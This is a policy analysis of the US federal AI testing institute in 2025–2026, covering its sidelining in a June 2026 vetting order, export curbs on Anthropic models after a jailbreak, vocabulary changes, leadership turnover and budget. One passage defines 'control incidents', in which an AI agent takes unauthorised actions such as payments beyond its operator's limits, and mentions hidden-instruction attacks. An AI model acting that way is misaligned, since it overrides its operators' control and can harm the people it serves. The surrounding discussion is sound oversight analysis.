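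On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting of new AI models. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that such a policy could weaken America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes two notable changes from the May draft. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some in the industry wanted 14, but Trump settled on 30. The final order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

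The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts three bodies in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had 60 days to do two things:

- **Create a classified benchmark.** It measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it.
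- **Design a voluntary framework.** Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

Trump expressly ruled out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models.

The order does not mention the institute. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, on the benchmark and the framework. The NSA's director must consult a shorter list of officials about a particular model, and that list does not include Commerce.

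The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* offered one explanation, citing reports that some officials wanted the traditional national security agencies to handle security questions about AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new framework might still build on the institute's evaluations because so much of the government's expertise was there. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that people would ask whether the institute's role was "being reduced or simply redefined". The Commerce Department declined to answer questions about it, and a White House spokesperson described Trump's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort".

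The new order changes the institute's role, though it does not formally contradict the mission of June 2025. In 2025 the institute was told to coordinate with the security agencies to develop evaluation methods. A year later, those agencies were developing the method themselves and had to consult the institute's parent department. This is formally compatible with the earlier mission because Lutnick had given the institute the lead only on *unclassified* evaluations, and the new benchmark is classified. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so responsibility for evaluating biological and chemical risks does not change.

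Expertise does not seem to explain the choice of lead agencies. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that the Treasury knows the security threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI risks. The NSA is better suited to secret tests of hacking ability, so a government might reasonably have chosen it as a leader of the work over a small office in a standards agency. But that would not explain leaving out that office, the only one that already had testing agreements with the companies.

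### The dispute over Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. After the release, Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

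The next day Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. The licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

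Accounts of the institute's part in this decision conflict. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that another part of the department handled assessments and cited the institute (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

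*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis by the AI policy news site Transformer, describes the institute as having a minor role. Its director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but the tests had little apparent influence. According to the analysis, the outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), apparently a repost of a Wired story, adds that the White House asked the NSA to help review the jailbreak, and that the NSA's confirmation prompted the restrictions.

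Anthropic's account makes Kessler's harder to accept. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that institute researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the institute thought so on 12 June, its assessment gave Lutnick little reason to act. But it may have tested the old safeguards only after the letter, or had other concerns about the model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in quoting the praise, and neither it nor Kessler cited a published assessment.

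Anthropic claimed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. The institute could have confirmed or refuted these claims with an independent test, which would have fallen within its stated duties on cybersecurity and American models. If the department had published the result, Congress would have had better evidence than the word of the company and the official who restricted it.

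The institute was more visible in the settlement. Its director held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials after the weekend, according to Transformer. Its researchers had tested the new safeguards by the time the department lifted the controls on 30 June. But Transformer credits Bessent and Wiles with pressing the department to reopen access. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.

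Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The Brennan Center observed that the Commerce Department was claiming broad power over access to models just after Trump had limited it to a consulting role in the new tests. The department's added power in AI policy came through its export bureau rather than its scientists.

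### Gold Eagle and the mission on paper

In July 2026 the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump had ordered in June. It collects reports of flaws, has them checked and coordinates repairs across government and critical industries, with the help of frontier AI models. The White House named the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as its partner agencies. NDTV described the institute as "notably absent" and listed Commerce as a participant, but the White House's launch announcement mentions neither the institute nor Commerce.

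The institute's absence from Gold Eagle is weaker evidence of demotion than the testing order, because it took away no existing duty. Gold Eagle mainly finds and repairs flaws in ordinary software, while the institute's main job is measuring what AI models can do. Including the institute would still have made sense, since it tests models for their ability to find such flaws and the Action Plan had given it a part in incident response.

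No one formally withdrew the mission during these months. Transformer concluded in July that the institute "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined", and two people familiar with its work told the site that testing and research continued. The institute would also reportedly play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards still under discussion. Its findings may have reached the lead agencies informally, because Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House officials whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to co-manage it, had formal roles under the June order.

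The institute can only test and advise, so being passed over still weakens it. Companies share unreleased models with it partly because they expect its opinion to count. Once the NSA's director decides which models the government treats as dangerous, a company with few engineers to spare for government testing has good reason to send those engineers to the NSA first. The institute could then carry out every duty on its list, but with poorer access to models and less effect on decisions.

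The institute's formal mission is also useful to the officials above it. When Congress asked who had assessed Anthropic's models, Kessler could point to the institute because assessing models was its job. If Transformer's account is right, he was using the institute's scientific reputation to defend a decision it had barely influenced. Outsiders cannot tell whether the account is right without seeing the assessment.

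Some members of Congress want to write the institute's existing role into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, would do this and commission a study of whether the institute needs more authority or should be moved out of NIST. Transformer argues that putting the role in statute would give the institute stability and some protection from political influence. A secretary could no longer rewrite its duties in a press release, but the president could still act on a model without consulting the institute unless Congress added that requirement.

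## How has the official vocabulary changed, and does it matter?

In March 2025 NIST removed the phrases "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the agreement that its outside research partners sign. In September 2026 Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" itself, and federal agencies now call the technology "super intelligence". The new wording made clear to NIST's staff and partners what the administration wanted. It is harder to tell whether it changed the research, partly because NIST has published so little about what its partners do.

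### The consortium's research agreement

In the first template for the consortium's research agreement, from December 2023, NIST listed the skills it expected members to bring and set tasks for working groups. Members received a new version in March 2025. Wired reported the differences in a story that EMEA Tribune carried as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*.

NIST removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the list of skills. It also dropped the development of tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling AI-generated text, images or sound. The new version asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". One working group was to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

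The first of these phrases echoes Trump's order of January 2025, and "human flourishing" echoes the Republican platform of 2024. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, told Wired that the changes came "pretty much" straight from the White House. Wired could not establish whether anyone there had helped write them. NIST's managers may have copied the phrases from the order without being told to, in order to protect the programme.

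In AI research, bias usually means that a system treats groups of people unequally. A lender's model might turn down women more often than men with the same finances, and a tester can measure this by comparing the two rates. Ideological bias is a political slant in a model's answers. A tester can look for it by, for example, asking for a poem about a politician from each party, but someone first has to decide what a neutral answer would look like. The slant can be to the left or the right. Wired cited a 2021 study in which Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning views.

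As far as Wired reported, NIST's partners had no definition of ideological bias to work from in March. Trump supplied something like one in July 2025, when he barred federal agencies from buying from companies whose chatbots display partisan bias. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), his order defined such bias as diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism", all targets of the American right. A tester who followed that list would look only for left-wing slant, even though Trump promised "strict impartiality" the same day. The order covers federal purchasing and does not bind the consortium, but it shows how the two meanings of bias can conflict. If a company corrects its model's unfair treatment of women, a federal buyer may count the correction as a diversity policy.

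### The renamed consortium

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. In the Federal Register notice, NIST (2026) cited the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Trump's January 2025 order and the AI Action Plan as its reasons. NIST announced that the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI systems. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces the new scope to the Action Plan, which recommended that the consortium help develop a measurement science to "promote the development of AI".

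The table shows the main terms from the first agreement to the renamed consortium. The last column is based on NIST's public descriptions, because NIST gives the current template only to qualifying applicants.

| Subject | Before March 2025 | March 2025 agreement | Renamed consortium, May–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills wanted | Include AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness | All three removed | All three still missing; "security vulnerabilities" on the list |
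| Synthetic content | Tools to authenticate, trace and label it | Removed | No task group devoted to it |
| Ideological bias | Not mentioned | Members to give priority to reducing it | Not mentioned in public descriptions |
| Misinformation | Covered through work on authentication and labelling | That work removed | One task group studies it for intelligence analysis |
| National advantage | No request to expand America's position | Testing tools to expand "America's global AI position" | Promotion of American AI systems |

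Before the renaming, NIST told applicants that the consortium was building a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI". That sentence was still in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) after an update on 5 June 2025, three months after "responsible AI" was removed from the agreement. For a while, NIST described the same project differently in public and in its contracts.

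The work has changed less than the vocabulary. Of the six new task groups, one revives the old consortium's work on chemical and biological security. Another, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, works with IARPA, the research-funding arm of the US intelligence agencies, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. Its stated goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, so misinformation remained an acceptable subject at NIST, at least where it might mislead those analysts. A third group is building tools to assess AI's risks and impacts.

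None of the six groups has labelling AI-generated images as its stated subject, so labelling is the best candidate for work that ended when the wording was dropped. But FedScoop found no public records of the old consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders cannot say how much work on labelling there was in the first place.

Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay in the consortium. The amendment limits how they may describe the consortium in public, a restriction unrelated to safety or bias that NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explained in July 2026. Members may describe it only with one prepared statement, about methods that promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". They may also repost NIST's announcements. They must send NIST drafts of op-eds and other outside articles for clearance. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members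 who go beyond the prepared text.

Part of this has an ordinary explanation, since NIST was answering a question about members boasting on LinkedIn about their membership, and its prepared statement includes a disclaimer that it endorses no products. But a rule against advertising does not need to cover op-eds. As NIST describes the rule, a university that disliked the consortium's new direction would apparently need NIST's clearance to publish an article about it. This restriction matters more for outside scrutiny than the loss of any one adjective, because members are best placed to report whether the research has changed.

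### The instruction to rewrite the Risk Management Framework

In its July 2025 Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. This instruction is more direct than anything in the research agreement because it names the terms to remove. NPR reported the plan the day it came out, in a story carried by WBHM, *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*.

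NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework by November 2026. Its news list that month, which still included items from the spring, has no announcement of one, and the consortium's May 2026 press release cites the Action Plan but mentions no revision. This evidence is indirect, but a new edition of NIST's best-known AI document would be hard to miss. The January 2023 text therefore still seems to be current, including its advice that organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks.

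Deleting that advice would change what NIST recommends. A company could still follow it, but a customer or employee who wanted it to could no longer cite NIST. Removing the reference to misinformation would have a similar effect on a company's list of possible harms. The company could still test for misinformation but would have one less reason to pay for the tests.

NIST, meanwhile, now makes less use of the framework in the consortium. It said in the old FAQ that members would help put the framework into practice, but it doesn't mention the framework in the May 2026 press release or the July FAQ. An agency can reduce a document's importance this way without editing it, and outsiders will find that harder to notice than a new edition.

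### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

Trump began promoting a new name for artificial intelligence in a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. He argued that the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to MeriTalk. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times published the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

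In the order, Trump justifies the change on technical grounds, writing that today's systems far exceed what scientists had in mind when they named the field 70 years ago and do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. He also wants federal terminology to reflect the "limitless opportunities" the technology creates. Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving AI's public image and points to a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The newspaper cites no official for this motive, but Trump's complaint that the old name sounds fake is also about image.

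Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies need not change existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents. Trump also declared that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". He did not explain what that means for a letter or an application that uses them.

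For now, the new term means the same as the old one. Trump defined it using the statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition presumably covers an email spam filter, even though Trump's reasons for the change concern only the most capable systems.

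Trump gave his science and technology assistant 60 days to propose a legal definition that does reflect those capabilities. The proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the existing one and identify other laws that would need amending. The deadline was 28 November 2026, and by 1 December there was no public sign of a proposal, though the White House may have one. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that he did not say in the order whether the proposal would become public.

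Trump has described the order as stronger than it is. It places no duty on private parties and contains no penalty, yet on 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On the day of the 60-day deadline, he criticised a Fox News journalist for using the old term and announced that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, would soon make the new one mandatory. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported this in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). The commission regulates securities markets, so such a rule might cover company filings but almost certainly not journalists' speech.

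### The new term in NIST's documents

NIST adopted the term within weeks. It posted a notice that it was updating its communications, and by 16 October the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Besides replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", the new name adds "Advancing" and puts innovation ahead of standards, while the abbreviation stays close to the old one. The institute's six duties are unchanged except that "SI" replaces "AI".

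The replacement is uneven. On the consortium's application page, which NIST updated on 20 October, applicants can offer "Super Intelligence Metrology" or "Super Intelligence Governance", but the form still has a question about their "AI expertise", and the group is still called the NIST AI Consortium. On the institute's page, NIST lists a research post on cheating in "AI agent evaluations" beneath a mission statement about SI systems. Some of these leftovers may be deliberate, since the order exempts historical documents and existing contracts, but the question on the current application form looks like an oversight.

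A stronger test of the new vocabulary came on 16 October, when NIST, the NSA and CISA had to name something new in the voluntary practices they published for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They chose "SI control incident", which National Law Review explains as an event in which an agent breaks through its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed, such as making an unauthorised payment. If an attacker uses a hidden instruction to trick the agent into making the payment, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

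The definition is careful. The agencies compare it with the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. The term "AI control incident" would have made the distinction just as clear, and readers outside the US government would have understood it at once.

"SI" can confuse readers because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities in practically every field. Someone who knows that meaning could read "super intelligence control incident" as a report that humans had lost control of such a system, when the event might be a coding agent sending an email it should not have sent. If officials call every chatbot a super intelligence, a researcher's warning about superintelligence may also sound like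 a warning about chatbots.

Members of Congress were using the research sense in the same week that Trump adopted the new one. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. The bills define it as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can act in ways capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An official who follows the order would have to say that the bills ban one kind of super intelligence and permit the rest. A voter who hears only that Democrats want to ban superintelligence, and that the government runs its new information website on super intelligence, has no easy way to know that the two terms mean different things.

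### What the wording can change

Official wording can signal what a government wants, determine which research is proposed or funded, and break the connection with existing laws and foreign standards. The evidence is by far the strongest for the first effect. NIST put phrases from a party platform and a presidential order into a research contract, and its partners understood where they came from. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported that by April 2025 the campaign against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. The name CAISSI mainly signals that the institute follows presidential instructions quickly, since its duties did not change with its name.

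The new vocabulary plausibly affects research proposals, but the effect is mostly undocumented. NIST asks applicants to describe their expertise under headings that it chooses, and it states that the consortium's activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". Arnold & Porter advises companies to consider carefully which terms they use in proposals and filings, because the executive branch has said it will not acknowledge the old ones. A fairness laboratory that wants to join could describe itself as a testing laboratory instead. Its research would then continue under another name, but outsiders would learn less from NIST's list about what members do. The laboratory could also decide not to apply, and nobody would record that.

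NIST is not publicly known to have rejected an applicant or ended a project because of its vocabulary. Wired reported in March 2025 that it was unclear whether the new agreement would affect most researchers' work, and the task groups of May 2026 suggest that much of it continued. NIST also says it selects members first come, first served from those who submit complete letters, which leaves less room for political screening than a grant competition would. The missing work on synthetic content is the main reason to think the wording had some effect. Research agreements from before and after March 2025 and a list of each group's projects would do much to settle the question.

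The break with statutes is small so far because Trump tied the new term to the old definition, so a lawyer can translate between them by changing two words. Still, someone who searches federal websites for "AI incident" may miss the October practices, and a company quoting both a statute and an agency's guidance has to use two names for one thing. Private contracts could make the split last longer. National Law Review predicts that the definitions of control incidents and near-misses will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If companies copy the label as well as the definition, "SI" could remain in their paperwork after a later president drops it.

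Foreign standards could present a similar problem, though there is no documented case of harm yet. One of the consortium's task groups prepares "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST submits to private-sector standards organisations. Those organisations and most foreign governments still write "artificial intelligence", so either NIST will have to use the old term in these drafts or someone else will have to put it back. This is inconvenient but does not hinder the science. The larger risk is that a foreign official mistakes a guide to ordinary AI agents for one about superhuman systems and sets it aside.

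A new legal definition would have much more effect than the change of name. If Congress replaced the current definition of artificial intelligence with one limited to the most capable systems, laws that rely on the current definition could stop covering ordinary software. A broader definition could extend those laws to products they don't cover now. NIST's own AI duties under the 2020 act depend on the current definition. Trump cannot change it by executive order, and from January 2027 he will need the agreement of a Congress in which Democrats hold both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some of those Democrats have already defined superintelligence in their bill to ban it.

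## Who has led the US institute, and with what staff and money?

Chris Fall resigned as director of the US institute on 20 July 2026 after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting head since then. Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, held the job for four days. The institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

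### The directors since 2024

In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer (NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). By April she had added five more people to the leadership team, including Paul Christiano. In late November 2026, the institute's official NIST page listed no director.

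| Dates | Head | Arrival | Departure | How firm is the reason for leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, director | Raimondo's choice | Announced it herself on LinkedIn | Not established; she left soon after the change of president |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| April 2026, four days | Collin Burns, director | Former Anthropic researcher | White House asked him to resign | Reportedly his past work at Anthropic; no reason on the record |
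| April to 20 July 2026 | Chris Fall, director | Adviser to the deputy commerce secretary | Resigned | No official reason; an official described the post as interim from the start |
| Since 20 July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting director | Already head of NIST | Still acting on 8 November | Does not apply |

The 14 months between Kelly and Burns are the least documented. When NIST presented its AI work to its outside advisory committee in March 2026, it listed the institute's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, as the speaker. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* counted Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, but it names only Fall and Burns, and Kelly had left more than 17 months earlier.

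### Kelly's exit and the cuts of February 2025

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Trump revoked the executive order behind the institute's work. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) noted that her exit left the institute's direction under Trump unclear. Agency heads often leave with the administration that chose them, so the change of administration is enough to explain her departure.

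When reports of large staff cuts appeared, neither the institute nor NIST, its parent agency, had a permanent head. Laurie Locascio had stepped down as NIST director at the start of the year, and Craig Burkhardt, who became deputy director in January 2025, was acting director (NIST's *Our Leadership Team*).

On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts were aimed at probationary staff, typically those in their first year at an agency. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) explains that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. Cutting staff by length of service could therefore have damaged the institute far more than NIST's older laboratories, even if nobody had planned to stop work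 on AI safety.

The institute survived, although Meyer had thought it was "effectively done for". It continued testing Anthropic's models through 2025, and by autumn 2026 it had six teams and offices in Washington and San Francisco. The figure of 500 was the upper end of a reported plan for dismissals across all of NIST. It remains unclear how many people NIST finally dismissed, or how many of them worked at the institute.

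The cuts were reported only a few weeks after Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and its understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing. Agencies across the government were also firing probationary workers, as part of a drive led by Elon Musk. The plan for NIST probably came from that drive more than from any judgement about AI testing.

### Burns's four days in April 2026

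The White House asked Collin Burns to resign shortly after he started as director. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that the White House did so after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Associated Press says he was fired.

A Wall Street Journal story from June 2026, carried as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that some officials traced the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February because it refused to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to SAN. (The export restrictions on Anthropic's models came later, in June, so they cannot explain the removal.)

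Burns lost the post, but the motive is less well established. Neither MeriTalk nor the Journal quotes an official explaining it on the record.

The White House may have had an ordinary concern about conflicts of interest. The institute tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, and a director who used to work for one of them might favour it or seem to. But an agency can usually deal with this by making the director sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. It can also check for conflicts before hiring. If the White House really learned of Burns's work at Anthropic only after he had started, the Commerce Department had either failed to mention it or not considered it a problem.

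The speed of Burns's removal fits the feud better than a worry about conflicts of interest. If the White House were worried about conflicts, it would be equally wary of a director from OpenAI or Google, whereas a feud would lead it to object only to people from Anthropic. Burns's successor came from inside the Commerce Department, so his appointment doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Fall's three months

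Chris Fall took over in April, about a week after the Post's report on Burns. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and later worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. A Commerce spokesperson said he brought "the scientific leadership needed" for America to lead in evaluating frontier models (MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*).

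Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which first reported Chris Fall's resignation as CAISI director, called it abrupt. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason, and a White House spokesperson declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026). However, a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

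Some evidence supports this. Fall had moved over from a job advising the deputy secretary, which is a natural way to fill a sudden gap, and Raman had reportedly spent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post. But the spokesperson who praised Fall in April did not hint at a short stay, and the department had nobody ready to replace him in July. All of this evidence would fit if the department planned to replace Fall and he left before it was ready.

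Trump left Fall's institute out of the June testing order, and officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments, all in the few weeks before he resigned. No public account describes Fall's resignation as a protest.

If the official was right about the interim post, Burns may be the only person since Kelly whom the government meant to keep as director. In July, Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but the Associated Press found the post still vacant on 8 November. There was no sign of an appointment by the end of that month.

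### The informal line to the White House

The Associated Press also reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the continuing conversations and asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for current staff. The story does not identify the office or the person who made the request.

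According to an October report relayed by CNA, three senior institute officials would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report's sources, a White House official and a senior Commerce official, held different positions from the people who told another news organisation about closer ties, so some such arrangement probably exists. Neither report makes clear whether the three officials would change jobs or just take instructions from someone new.

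Officially, the institute's reporting line has not changed. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026 and still online in November, describes the institute as "a research unit reporting directly to the NIST Director". A formal transfer would normally produce a memo or a new organisation chart that Congress could ask to see, but an informal request from the president's advisers may produce no document. An official who receives such a request still knows that ignoring it could be unwise.

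Critics worry that the White House will politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The AP story includes no example of the White House changing a test result.

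Others, unnamed in the story, think closeness to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument about prominence has some force, because the institute seems to have had little influence when Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June, and White House advisers would find it harder to overlook officials who reported to them. The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the budget and Kratsios had already supported more resources in July, before the reported move.

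The critics also have some recent evidence. According to the Journal's June story, Cairncross was among the officials who told the institute to stop publishing its assessments, so more contact with him had already made the institute less visible to the public. Its staff could gain influence inside the government while outsiders learn less about their findings, and then both camps would be partly right.

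The arrangement may already have changed again. In November the administration replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to a Journal story that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A person familiar with the change said Trump supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job. It is unclear whether Davies will also take over supervising the institute, because Cairncross had no formal reporting line that would pass to her with the office.

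### Where the Super Intelligence Force fits

Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In September he called AI a "national security issue" and rejected calls to pause its development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Susie Wiles was chief of staff in October, but Stephen Miller had replaced her by the time Cairncross left. The reported charter names three vice-chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Vice President J. D. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members.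 The published names do not include Lutnick or Raman, though the list may be incomplete.

The Force is outside the institute's chain of command and can affect its work mainly by advising Trump. Clayton's group has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation. If the 120 days began when Trump named Clayton, the report is due in early February 2027. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches to the government.

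Standards for advanced models are close to the institute's own work. If Trump adopted the Force's recommendations on them, the institute's scientists could have to carry out a plan written by people whose main expertise is in other fields. The scientists could also help write the plan, since the Force is supposed to consult federal agencies.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief on the Force frames model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He thought this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The charter does list civil liberties, so the report will give an early indication of whether he is right. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

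### Ten million dollars a year

The institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The budget was therefore already small under Biden and was not cut under Trump. The Associated Press comparison implies that the British institute has around $80 million, but this is a rough guide because the story lacks details of what each budget covers.

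Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said testing experts were especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. The institute's strongest supporters in Congress want far more money for it, and a House bill would double its funding to $20 million a year.

The institute's workload has grown. NIST says on its careers page that the 2025 AI Action Plan gave the institute 17 tasks, including security research, standards and analysis of foreign competition. Divided equally, the budget would come to less than $600,000 per task, and it would also have to cover computing and any testing the institute was already doing. At the salaries AI companies pay, $600,000 would hire few engineers, though companies and other agencies may share some of the costs.

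In *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, NIST invited a wide range of AI experts to help with these tasks, with federal jobs among the options. By autumn 2026, all six of the institute's teams were listed as "not hiring at this time", though the team that measures how AI performs in real workplaces still took part in a National Academies research associateship programme. NIST does not explain the halt. The teams could be full, short of money, or waiting for a permanent director.

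### Changing the agenda without an instruction

A director decides which requests to accept, asks for money and complains when other offices take over the institute's work. Raman has to do all this while running all of NIST, and he is also the person a director would normally complain to. When Weeks removed Astin in 1953, the bureau's staff had a leader to rally around, and the public could see that he was gone. If the post is empty, superiors have nobody to dismiss and meet less resistance when they change priorities.

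Short tenures discourage long projects, and House members warned in 2023 that good evaluation methods could take years to develop. A leader who expects to leave in three months can finish existing work and answer urgent requests, but has little reason to start research that a successor might cancel. Urgent requests mostly come from the officials above them, so the institute's work will tend to follow those officials' immediate concerns.

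A fixed budget has a similar effect when the government adds tasks. Suppose ten people test American models for dangerous abilities, and the White House then asks for studies of Chinese ones. Without money for new staff, the institute might move four of the ten to the Chinese models. It would still test American models, as its mission requires, but with only six people, even though nobody had ordered a cut.

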